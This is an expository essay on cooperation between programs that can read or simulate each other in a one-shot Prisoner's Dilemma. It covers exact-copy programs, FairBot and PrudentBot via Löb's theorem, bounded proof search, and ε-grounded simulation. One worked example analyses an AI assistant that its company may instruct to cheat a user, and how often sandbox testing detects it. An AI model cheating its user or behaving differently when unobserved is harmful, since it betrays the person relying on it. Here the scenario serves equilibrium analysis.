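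Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. If Rose submits a program that always defects, no program can bring Bill more than 1. But submitting the exact-copy program against hers costs him nothing, because it defects too. (Tennenholtz showed that programs that compare texts can also support many outcomes other than mutual cooperation and mutual defection.)

Mimics can't exploit the exact-copy program as they exploited the secret handshake. Biologists have discussed a weakness like the handshake's in the *green-beard effect*, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them help others with the label. A mimic could have the label and receive help without giving any. In Howard's model, the label is the program's whole text, which also determines what the program does, so any program that passes as a copy also cooperates. The chance of exploitation in Gauthier's condition is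 therefore zero. If everyone else defects, the exact-copy program does better than an unconditional defector however few copies there are, as long as it sometimes meets one.

### What one added comment does

Programmers often add comments, notes for human readers that have no effect when the program runs. Suppose Rose adds the comment "for the cap exchange" to her instructions and also to the quoted text, so that her program still recognizes its own copies. Her program still follows the same rule as Bill's, but their texts now differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1 instead of 2.

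If she forgets to add the comment to the quoted text, she does even worse. Her program rebuilds the original text without the comment, finds that it matches Bill's program, and cooperates. His program compares its own text with hers, finds the comment, and defects, so Rose loses her cap because of a comment that doesn't affect how her program runs.

Howard noticed that a few extra spaces would have the same effect. A population could then contain many types of program that are almost identical but cooperate only within their own type, which he remarks is "scarcely unknown in the real world". If ten players all submit the same text, each gets 18 from nine meetings. If five of them use a version with an extra space, each player gets only 13, the same as when the other five were defectors. With a hundred equally common versions in a large population, the average payoff per meeting is about 1.01,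 hardly better than if everyone always defected.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) calls this equilibrium fragile and unlikely to occur in practice, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". Both descriptions are fair when the players write their programs separately, since they are very unlikely to produce the same text. But players who can talk beforehand could agree on a text. Neither would gain by then submitting a different one, because the other's program would defect.

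### How much can the texts differ?

A program can recognize more partners if it compares only the parts that matter. Howard suggests a program that finds the subroutine, or section of code, that its opponent uses to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and compares it with its own. If the two subroutines are identical, the programs cooperate, even if they are otherwise very different.

He uses this suggestion to answer the objection that two players with the same program are really one individual and so face no dilemma. Two programs may share only their way of playing this game, just as twins share their genes and are still separate people. The exact-copy program also works when each player cares only about its own payoff. If each instead added the other's payoff to its own, it would get 4 from mutual cooperation, 3 if only one of them cooperated and 2 from mutual defection, so cooperation would be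 best whatever the other did.

Howard also describes a pair of programs that recognize each other but not themselves. Each cooperates with the other and defects against its own copies. He compares this to symbiosis, in which unrelated organisms benefit each other.

But a defector could include the right subroutine and never use it, or run it and ignore the result. So Bill's program has to check that Rose's program uses the subroutine to choose its act. This is easy if all programs must follow a fixed layout. Without such a restriction, no method works for every program, because computer scientists have proved that no program can always tell from another's text what the other will do.

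Mikio Nakayama's *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* generalizes Howard's program to one that cooperates with its "kin" and with no other program. Kinship can be any relation that divides programs into groups and that a program can check. For example, two programs might be kin if their texts are the same after spaces and comments are removed. Rose's comment would then make no difference. The definition is self-referential, because such a program must recognize others as kin to itself, but Nakayama uses the *recursion theorem*, a general result that lets programs refer to their own texts, to show that these programs exist.

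Nakayama also proves that some programs sacrifice themselves for the kin of another program. The kin-recognizing programs are evolutionarily stable, but the self-sacrificing ones are not. A broader definition of kinship is therefore safe only if every program that counts as kin also cooperates. Ignoring comments when comparing programs meets this requirement because comments never affect what a program does. Ignoring a line of instructions might not, since that line could make the program defect.

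A program that ignores comments still defects against one that expresses the same policy in different instructions. It also defects against the original exact-copy program, although both were designed to cooperate with their own kind. Howard says that cooperating with a wider range of opponents without becoming open to exploitation seems "a genuine problem". Comparing texts gives "I will cooperate if you are like me" a definite meaning and result, but that result is defection against almost every partner that would have been willing to cooperate. Such a program reads its opponent's whole text only to check whether it matches its own, not to work out what the opponent would do.

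## Can an agent prove that the other will cooperate without assuming it?

Bill's program could try to work out what Rose's program will do, instead of comparing the two programs' texts. It could run her program, but two programs that run each other may never stop. It could also try to prove what her program will do. If every branch of a program ends in an instruction to cooperate, for example, a reader can tell without following any of the branches that the program will never defect.

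In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a program called *FairBot*, which searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. It refers to itself by the same trick as the exact-copy program. We assume for now that it can search through all proofs, however long.

FairBot cooperates with an unconditional cooperator because it easily finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. It defects against an unconditional defector because there is no such proof. It cooperates with a copy of itself only if it finds a proof that the copy cooperates. Since the copy is the same program facing the same opponent, FairBot must first find a proof that FairBot itself cooperates.

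The two copies cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Most people expect them to defect, since each needs a proof before it will cooperate and neither has an instruction to go first. A proof would apparently have to show that Rose's program finds a proof that Bill's program finds a proof, and so on forever. When Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this problem to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, around 95% predicted defection.

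### Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues let FairBot search for proofs in *Peano arithmetic*, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Any text can be coded as a number, including the text of a program or a proof. "This program cooperates when it receives that text" and "there is a proof of this statement" can therefore both be written as statements about numbers, so Peano arithmetic can express facts about its own proofs.

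Let □*A* stand for "there is a proof of *A* in Peano arithmetic". If *A* says that Rose's program cooperates, □*A* says only that a certain kind of text exists. One might think that "if □*A*, then *A*" is always easy to prove, since proofs are supposed to establish truths. Löb showed that it is provable only when *A* itself is:

> If Peano arithmetic proves "if there is a proof of *A*, then *A*", then it proves *A*.

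*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. Suppose someone proved in Peano arithmetic that if the hypothesis has a proof, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, there would then be a proof of the hypothesis itself, even though the first result seems like no progress towards one.

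The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let *A* be any statement for which Peano arithmetic proves "if □*A*, then *A*", and let *L* be the sentence "If there is a proof of this sentence, then *A*."

1. Suppose that there is a proof of *L*. Then there is a proof of what *L* says, which is "if □*L*, then *A*".
2. There is also a proof of □*L*, because checking a proof is a routine calculation that Peano arithmetic can reproduce.
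3. Together these two proofs make a proof of *A*.
4. If there is a proof of *A*, then *A* is true, by the assumption about *A*. So *A* is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if there is a proof of *L*, then *A*. But this is exactly what *L* says, so we have now proved *L*.
6. Since there is a proof of *L*, steps 1 to 4 apply without the supposition, and *A* follows.

Every step can be written out in Peano arithmetic, so the result is a proof of *A* of the kind that FairBot searches for.

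### Why two FairBots cooperate

Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy. Let *A* be the statement that it does. FairBot is programmed to cooperate with its copy if there is a proof of *A*, so we can prove from its program that if *A* is provable, then *A* is true. By Löb's theorem, there is then a proof of *A*. FairBot finds it and cooperates, and so does the copy.

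This argument is short because one statement describes both programs, but it doesn't require them to be identical. Suppose Bill and Rose write their own FairBots in different programming languages. Let *A* now be the statement that Bill's program cooperates with Rose's, and let *B* be the statement that Rose's cooperates with Bill's.

1. Bill's program cooperates if there is a proof that Rose's does, so *A* holds if *B* is provable. In the same way, *B* holds if *A* is provable. Both facts follow from reading the programs.
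2. Suppose there is a proof of "*A* and *B*". Then there is a proof of *A* and a proof of *B*.
3. By step 1, *B* and *A* are then both true.
4. So Peano arithmetic proves "if there is a proof of '*A* and *B*', then *A* and *B*".
5. By Löb's theorem, it proves "*A* and *B*".

Bill's program finds the proof of *B*, Rose's finds the proof of *A*, and they exchange caps. The comment that made Rose's exact-copy program defect would make no difference here, because step 1 still holds for a program with a comment in it. Barasz and colleagues prove more generally that a class of programs, including FairBot, treats two opponents alike whenever Peano arithmetic can prove that the opponents always behave alike.

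### Where the circle breaks

Let *A* and *B* be the statements that the first and second agents cooperate. If each agent imitates the other, the conditions are "*A* if and only if *B*" and "*B* if and only if *A*", which both mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfy. For two FairBots, the conditions are "*A* if and only if □*B*" and "*B* if and only if □*A*", where □ means "it is provable that". Once the programs are written, whether a proof of *B* exists is a fixed mathematical fact, and neither program has to act to settle it.

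The proof also doesn't use cooperation as a premise. It starts from what each program would do if a certain proof existed, which can be read from the program's code. One step temporarily assumes that a proof exists, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption. The argument also avoids the infinite regress, because it relies on what a successful search would lead to and doesn't have to repeat the search.

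The same method does not prove that two FairBots defect, although mutual defection also seems consistent with their rule. The proof would have to begin with "if there is a proof that they defect, then they defect". But FairBot defects when there is *no* proof of cooperation, and a proof of defection does not by itself rule out a proof of cooperation. Ruling it out requires assuming that Peano arithmetic never proves both a statement and its opposite. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this about itself if it is true, so the argument for defection cannot start.

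The result is reversed if a program cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell call this program CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", and call FairBot with a limited search DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". Two copies of CUPOD both defect, whereas two copies of DUPOC both cooperate. A proof that the CUPOD copies defect would make them defect, so Löb's theorem supplies that proof. This happens even though CUPOD seems more generous than DUPOC, since it never defects against an opponent that cooperates.

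### Why no program can exploit FairBot

A logic is *sound* if everything it proves is true. FairBot cooperates only if it has a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. If the logic is sound, the opponent cooperates whenever FairBot does, so FairBot never gets 0. This holds no matter who wrote the opponent or how devious its code is.

Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium. If Rose submits FairBot, no program Bill submits can defect while hers cooperates, so he cannot get more than the 2 he gets by submitting FairBot himself.

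FairBot can mistakenly defect against a program that would cooperate. If Bill's program is so complicated that Rose's FairBot finds no proof that it will cooperate, FairBot defects and Bill gets 0. Critch and colleagues consider this an advantage because it rewards opponents for cooperating in a way that is easy to verify. FairBot and the exact-copy program also defect against each other.

### PrudentBot

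FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, like Gauthier's constrained maximizer. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator exploits them, but two such agents had no reliable way to recognize each other. *PrudentBot*, which Barasz and colleagues also introduce, solves this problem. It cooperates if it can prove two things, and otherwise defects:

- its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- its opponent defects against an unconditional defector.

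An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. FairBot passes both tests, and so does another PrudentBot. The table shows what the program in each row gets from the program in each column:

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

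The second test needs a stronger logic than the first. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because there is no proof that the defector cooperates. Proving that FairBot does so requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent logic proves everything, including that defectors cooperate. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot runs the second test in a system that adds it as an axiom. Once that system proves that two PrudentBots would each defect against a defector, only the first test remains, and Löb's theorem shows that they pass it, as it did for FairBot.

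PrudentBot must also check how its opponent behaves toward a third party. Suppose a program in the same class decides only by what it can prove about its opponent's behaviour toward itself, and that it provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates with it, as an unconditional cooperator does. The program cannot tell the two apart, so it must cooperate with both.

Barasz and colleagues expect some readers to prefer FairBot's treatment of trusting opponents, and answer with a deliberately silly example about someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so it is technically an unconditional cooperator in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Nobody would cooperate in return by infecting their friends. The example shows that some things that behave like unconditional cooperators have no claim to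 our cooperation. But the objection to Danielson was about trusting people, who may still have one.

No program, including PrudentBot, does best against every opponent, because for any program there is a possible opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program. Barasz and colleagues describe a "TrollBot" that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector. PrudentBot scores 1 against TrollBot, while an unconditional cooperator scores 2.

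### When the search has a limit

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, so Critch limits FairBot to proofs of at most *k* characters. If it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates, it defects. With a limit of ten characters, it would defect even against an unconditional cooperator, because any proof of cooperation would be longer.

Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof searches. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy". Suppose the logic proves that, for every *k*, if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. Then *p*(*k*) is true for every *k* above some threshold. FairBot's instructions again satisfy this condition, so two copies with a large enough limit cooperate.

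Once the limit is large enough, the proof always fits within it, because the proof grows much more slowly than the limit does. The argument is the same for every *k*, and only the number itself has to be filled in. Raising the limit from a million to a billion adds only three digits to that number, so the proof becomes only somewhat longer.

"Large enough" means above this threshold. The theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value, so Bill can't use it to work out whether a billion characters is enough. Critch also shows that the two programs need not have the same text or the same limit. They cooperate if both limits are large enough, each program always cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and each searches further when its opponent's text is longer.

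Critch and colleagues describe another program whose rule is closer to the wording of a conditional promise. It cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". With a large enough limit, the program cooperates with its copies and with FairBot, and no opponent can exploit it. Two copies don't get stuck waiting for each other, because a proof that both cooperate would also prove this conditional, and so would again cause both to cooperate.

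### FairBot against its mirror image

CUPOD is FairBot with cooperation and defection swapped. When they play each other, FairBot searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that FairBot defects. Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot would defect and CUPOD would cooperate, but could not prove it. Swapping the two acts in the programs does not swap them in the logic that checks the proofs, which weakened a symmetry argument that had seemed promising.

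Duclaux and colleagues remove this obstacle by specifying the logic exactly. They use Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each act. They add an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof therefore produces another valid proof of the same length.

FairBot's search and CUPOD's search are mirror images, so they succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, FairBot would have a proof that CUPOD cooperates, but CUPOD would defect. A sound logic cannot prove a false statement, so both searches fail. FairBot therefore defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. This holds for every search limit, as long as both programs have the same one.

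Both programs were looking for proofs of true statements, since CUPOD does cooperate and FairBot does defect. But each statement is true only because a search failed, which can be hard to prove. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, within its limit, that it defects. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate and the proved statement would be false. So it defects, and the statement is true. If a proof that the search fails always fitted within the same limit, the program would have found a proof that it defects. So the proof that a search fails is sometimes longer than the search's limit.

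This causes trouble for PrudentBot. To pass its second test, FairBot must provably defect against a defector, which requires a proof that FairBot's search fails. Barasz and colleagues could use a stronger logic for this, but Duclaux and colleagues, working with limited searches, can only use longer ones. Duclaux and colleagues construct a PrudentBot that uses the same limit for both tests and still defects against unconditional cooperators. It cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy if the required proofs fit within the limit, and defects against both if they don't. Whether they fit depends on an unsolved problem about the length of consistency proofs.

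Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a computer system that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Twelve programs can be paired in 78 ways, counting each program against its own copy. The team settled 69 of these pairings and showed how the other nine depend on open questions about proof length.

They also found a mistake in the earlier work by Critch and colleagues, which included an easy exercise about a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The answer given was that the program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but with a large enough limit it defects against everyone. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. A proof that the program defects would therefore prove the conditional and make the program defect, so Löb's theorem guarantees that it does. When Bill says "if I give you my cap,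 you'll keep yours", he means that Rose's choice depends on his, whereas the program's "if" is true whenever Bill keeps his cap.

In a further calculation, Duclaux and colleagues let players choose among eight programs, with full access to each other's texts and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but others bring certain cooperation, and in all of these each player submits FairBot at least one time in nine. They also simulated populations in which successful programs spread, and every one ended in full cooperation. FairBot often survived alongside unconditional cooperators, which exploiters could have invaded if they had been alone. (These results assume that the doubtful proofs don't fit within the limit. If they do fit, about 96% of the populations reach full cooperation.)

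### How long would the search take?

The simplest search goes through every possible text in alphabetical order and checks whether each one is a proof. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are more than 10¹⁶⁹ texts of 100 characters, and a full proof that two FairBots cooperate would be far longer. No computer could finish such a search. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove theorems about what the programs would do instead of running them.

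Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Critch and colleagues point out that if the search happened to try the right proof first, two FairBots would cooperate in a fraction of a second. The theorem holds whatever the order of the search, so the players could put a suitable proof first. They could also safely send each other proofs along with their programs, since a bad proof would fail the check.

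But a proof prepared in advance has to fit the two programs that meet, and the more varied the programs are, the more of the work the players must do at that point. Critch and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary computer could run two FairBots with a cleverer search, but how different the programs' texts could be remains an open problem. The computation required is therefore a serious objection to using FairBot with strangers. It is much less serious for players who can prepare together. They could also agree on an exact-copy program, but with FairBot, small differences between their programs would do no harm.

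### Whose logic?

Bill and Rose can use different logics, as long as the two share enough for the Löb argument to work in both. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot's logic includes the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the other's includes the axiom that it is inconsistent. The two FairBots still cooperate because the Löb argument uses neither axiom.

Safety is more demanding. The logic with the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent is unsound, assuming that Peano arithmetic is in fact consistent, and an opponent can exploit this. For example, the opponent could be a program that cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. This program always defects, but the unsound logic proves that it cooperates, so a FairBot that uses that logic, with no limit on its search, cooperates and gets nothing in return.

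FairBot cannot rule this out by proving its own logic sound. By Löb's theorem, a logic that could prove "if there is a proof of *A*, then *A*" for every *A* would prove every statement, including false ones. Whoever submits FairBot therefore has to trust its logic on other grounds. This is a small assumption for Peano arithmetic, which mathematicians rely on all the time. Trusting that the text Rose receives is the program Bill will run is a bigger assumption, and no proof about the text can establish it.

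The proofs can be about probabilities. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability *q* if it proves that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. With *q* at 0.9 and a large enough search limit, two copies both cooperate at least 80% of the time. They suggest that agents that don't use formal proofs might get similar results if they can represent how they form beliefs and the resources this takes, though no theorem yet covers such agents.

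### Is the proof a reason to cooperate?

When Bill deliberates about his cap, he wants to know what he will gain by handing it over or keeping it. A proof that he will hand it over does not show this. FairBot's program does not include payoffs, so two FairBots would cooperate even in a game where mutual cooperation was the worst outcome for both.

The proof that Rose will cooperate seems to give Bill a reason to defect, since he would then get 3 instead of 2. Critch discusses this objection in terms of causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes. Two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time. Neither answer affects the other, so it seems that either FairBot could gain by printing "defect". Critch replies that this is logically impossible, because no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates with it.

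The reply is convincing for someone deciding which program to submit. Against Rose's FairBot, Bill gets 2 if he submits his own FairBot and at most 1 if he submits a program that defects. This is an ordinary payoff reason that even a straightforward maximizer would accept. Once Bill has submitted his program, he has nothing left to decide, and it doesn't matter whether the program has a reason for what it does.

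The case is different if Bill himself has to act on the proof. Rose can prove that he will cooperate only if she can first prove that finding a proof of her cooperation would lead him to cooperate. If he would instead stop and ask which act is better for him, he would keep his cap. The premise would then be false, so a sound logic could not prove it, and the argument could not start. Löb's theorem solves the circularity problem for agents who are sure to follow their rule, but it does not solve the compliance problem.

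Even reliable agents may find this way of reaching a belief strange. Critch and colleagues recall a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes it will. A patient who knows this and reasons as Löb's theorem describes will come to believe in the cure and get better. His belief is then true, although he had no independent evidence for it beforehand.

Two ordinary imitators could not reason like this, because expecting defection is as self-fulfilling for them as expecting cooperation. If their logic proved both that a proof of cooperation would make them cooperate and that a proof of defection would make them defect, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that they do both. To use the argument, they must first choose which act requires a proof, and they will cooperate only if they choose cooperation.

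Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions, each of which has adopted policies that will make it cooperate once it concludes that the other will. After inspecting each other's policies and staff, both sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate, and the prediction triggers the policies that make it true. The statement is not a contract and adds no penalties. It would have no effect on an institution whose directors could still vote to defect after reading it.

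## Can an agent find out what the other will do by simulating it?

Bill's program could run Rose's program to see what it does, instead of using logic to work it out. Bill needs a working copy of her program but doesn't have to understand it. Comments and spacing make no difference, because a simulation shows only how the program behaves. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer favour this approach partly because it works on programs such as large neural networks, about which it may be impossible to prove anything.

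The obvious program simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the result. This works well if only one player uses it. Suppose Bill submits this program and Rose submits one that decides without running anything. Bill's program soon finishes the simulation, and Rose gets his cap only if her program cooperates. But if both players submit the copying program, the two programs run each other forever, because neither has an instruction that produces an answer without running the other.

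### A small chance of cooperating outright

Oesterheld repairs this with one extra line. His *ε-grounded FairBot*, which searches for no proofs despite its name, has two instructions:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and do what it does.

Suppose Bill and Rose both submit this program with ε set at 0.01. Bill's program will probably run Rose's, which will probably run another copy of Bill's. But each run has a 1% chance of ending the chain by cooperating outright. The chance that the chain is still going after *n* runs is 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The chance that it lasts beyond 1,000 runs is about 1 in 23,000. Its average length is 1/ε, or 100 runs.

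The last run in the chain cooperates. The run that started it copies this, and so does every run before that, back to Bill's own program. Rose's program starts a separate chain, which ends in the same way. The two programs therefore always cooperate, even though each uses chance.

Only one of the programs needs the extra line. If Rose submits the simple copying program, the chain still ends at a copy of Bill's program, and both players still cooperate.

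To see whether Bill could do better with another program, let *x* be the probability that his program cooperates with Rose's FairBot. When her program simulates his, it runs the same text on the same input, so his program cooperates with probability *x* there too. Rose's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*x*. With the running payoffs, Bill starts from 1, loses 1 if he cooperates and gains 2 if Rose does, so on average he gets

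1 − *x* + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*x*] = 1 + 2ε + *x*(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below one half, this rises with *x*, and Bill does best to cooperate every time, for a payoff of 2. If ε is above one half, he does best to defect every time, because Rose's program cooperates too often regardless of what he does. The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which put the limit at two thirds.

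Within the limit, a lower ε protects FairBot better against defectors but makes the chain longer:

| ε | Average runs when two FairBots meet | Unconditional defector gets from FairBot | FairBot gets from unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

In episode 49 of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan suggests to Oesterheld that this back-and-forth simulation is wasteful. Oesterheld largely agrees, but thinks a clever compiler could avoid most of it. Once it recognized the pattern, the compiler could draw the length of the chain at random and work out the result without starting the simulations.

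### What the small chance does

Pure copying doesn't settle what two imitators do. If *a* and *b* are the chances that Bill's and Rose's programs cooperate, it requires only that *a* = *b*, which leaves every value from 0 to 1 open. For two ε-grounded FairBots, the conditions are

*a* = ε + (1 − ε)*b* and *b* = ε + (1 − ε)*a*.

For any ε > 0, however small, the only solution is *a* = *b* = 1. Cooperating outright is the only step in the procedure that doesn't depend on the other player. Campbell worried that nothing would ever trigger cooperation between conditional cooperators, but this step does.

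If both programs instead defected outright with probability ε and otherwise copied, they would always defect. If Bill's program cooperated outright with a small probability ε and Rose's defected outright with the same probability, the result would depend on which program's outright move ended the chain of simulations. Each program would cooperate about half the time, and each player would get about 1.5. The players no longer need to agree on the exact text of their programs, but they still need to agree that the outright move should be cooperation.

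Oesterheld compares his program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real game to the last. He shows how to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs in the same way, as long as they react only to the opponent's last move. The programs have the same strengths and weaknesses as the strategies. For example, FairBot loses ε to a defector, just as tit for tat loses a little in the first round.

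FairBot also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, and Filan finds it sad that it never takes advantage of them. Oesterheld is less sure. There is no reason to cooperate with a rock that happens to have "cooperate" written on it, but a program that always cooperates may come from a player who chooses at random between that program and others, one of which checks how its opponent treats unconditional cooperators. An agent that seems to face an unconditional cooperator might then be in a simulation run as part of that check. Exploiting unconditional cooperators would also be hard, because FairBot would have to simulate its opponent twice, once against itself and once against a defector, and extra simulations can bring back the endless regress.

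### Which outcomes can simulation support?

The regress returns with three players. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. When ε is small, each run starts nearly two more on average, and those start nearly four. Cooper and colleagues calculate that when ε is below one half, the probability that the process ends is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 1% when ε is 0.01.

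A program can avoid this by simulating only one of the other players, picked at random. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a program that sees a defection can punish everyone by defecting. It fails in games where the punishment must target the right player. If Bill simulates Rose and sees her defect, she may be defecting unprovoked, or she may be punishing someone she saw defect in her own simulation.

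Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by having each program fix the depth of its simulations before running any. In one version, all the programs receive the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each finds the first number below ε. If that is the fourth number, the program has three earlier steps to simulate. It first simulates all the programs with the first three numbers removed from the list. The list now starts with a number below ε, so they all act without simulating anyone. It then repeats this with only the first two numbers removed, and finally with only the first removed, which gives it a history of three rounds to respond to. Each simulated program has fewer steps to simulate than the program that started it, so the process has to end. If the programs don't store their results, the average running time is infinite for small ε, because they repeat the same simulations.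 If they store and reuse them, it is finite.

With a shared list, these programs can support almost any outcome in which each player gets more than the others could hold them to. Results of this kind are known as *folk theorems*. In the running example, Bill and Rose can each guarantee themselves 1 by defecting, so the programs can support any achievable pair of payoffs above 1, including some unfair ones. If Rose always cooperates and Bill cooperates 60% of the time, he gets 2.4 and she gets 1.2. Rose would still do worse by refusing these terms if Bill's program then defected.

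The list lets the players coordinate their punishments. Without it, each program draws its own random numbers, and the folk theorem still holds in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's act, except for outcomes that themselves require coordinated randomizing. The running example is such a game, since cooperating always lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

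Cooper and colleagues use a story about three pirates sharing 30 gold pieces to show what can go wrong in other games. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces an equal split that leaves everyone with 9 after costs. A pirate who hires a lawyer alone can't stop a defector, so the two who aren't defecting have to hire one at the same time.

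Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. Each of the other programs runs its own independent simulations, which show a defection at most three quarters of the time. The chance that both hire a lawyer is therefore only 9/16, and sometimes they do so when the first pirate is cooperating. He averages 10.75, which is more than the 10 he would get by being honest. If the other pirates punished him by defecting instead, he would still average about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no program that relies on simulation alone can sustain full cooperation among the pirates, although programs that compare texts can.

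Simulating the other agent twice sometimes works better than simulating it once. In another of their examples, a sender can keep $3 or pass it to a receiver, for whom it doubles to $6. The receiver either keeps it all or returns $4. If the sender simulates him once and passes on the money when he shares in the simulation, he can raise his average from $2 to $2.25 by keeping everything a quarter of the time, at random. If she simulates him twice, with fresh random numbers, and requires him to share both times, he can't average more than $2. She can safely simulate him because his program doesn't simulate hers.

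### When looking is optional and costs something

FairBot copies the move it sees because it is programmed to. A straightforward maximizer who simulated Rose and saw her cooperate would keep his cap and take hers. He would also keep his cap if he saw her defect, so the simulation would not change his choice and he would pay nothing for it.

Simulating is worth more in games where the simulator wants to cooperate with a trustworthy partner. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to learn the other's action and then choose the best response. In their main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000. If the assistant is honest, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has told it to cheat, it takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice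 expects Bobble to cheat and walks away.

Now suppose Alice can spend $7,000 to test the assistant in a sandbox. If she always tested it, Bobble would always be honest, but then she would be wasting her money. If she never did, Bobble would cheat. In the equilibrium with simulation, each side makes the other indifferent:

- Alice tests the assistant five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Cheating brings Bobble $150,000 one time in six, which averages $25,000, the same as honesty.
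- Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Testing saves Alice $100,000 in 7% of cases, so it is worth exactly the $7,000 it costs.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000, so both are better off than if she had walked away. Walking away without testing is also an equilibrium if Alice expects Bobble to cheat often enough. Cheaper tests make Bobble more honest but don't make Alice test more often. If a test cost $1,000, Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time, and Alice would still test five times out of six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cheating and being honest.

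The ability to simulate the other player can also hurt the simulator. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game with an equilibrium worth 2 to the simulator and 1 to the other player. If the other player knows that she will simulate him and adapt to what she sees, her simulation lets him commit to an act to which her best response gives him 2 and her only 1. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator benefits. Simulation can even leave both players worse off if they can cooperate only while the simulated player keeps something private.

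### Agents who might be inside the simulation

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, look for a way for straightforward maximizers to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself. They imagine a device that simulates both agents playing the game and shows them the result before they choose. The agents care only about what happens in the real game.

A device that runs a single simulation, in which the simulated agents have no device of their own, doesn't help. An agent who has just watched a simulation knows that it is real itself and that nobody will respond to what it does now, so it defects. Both agents can foresee this, so what they see in the simulation makes no difference.

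The situation changes if every simulated agent has the device too. To prevent an endless regress, the device does not run a simulation 1% of the time, and the agents then choose without seeing anything. An average run contains a hundred pairs of agents, only one of which is real. The simulated agents see the same kind of display as the real ones, so no agent can tell which pair it is in.

Suppose each agent cooperates unless it has seen a defection in a simulation. An agent that defects gains if it is real, but it is probably simulated. In that case, its defection makes every pair above it defect, including the real one. An agent that defected whenever the device refused would get 3 in the 1% of cases where the real agents see no simulation and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.02, compared with 2 from cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium if the device refuses at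 most half the time, the same limit as for FairBot's ε.

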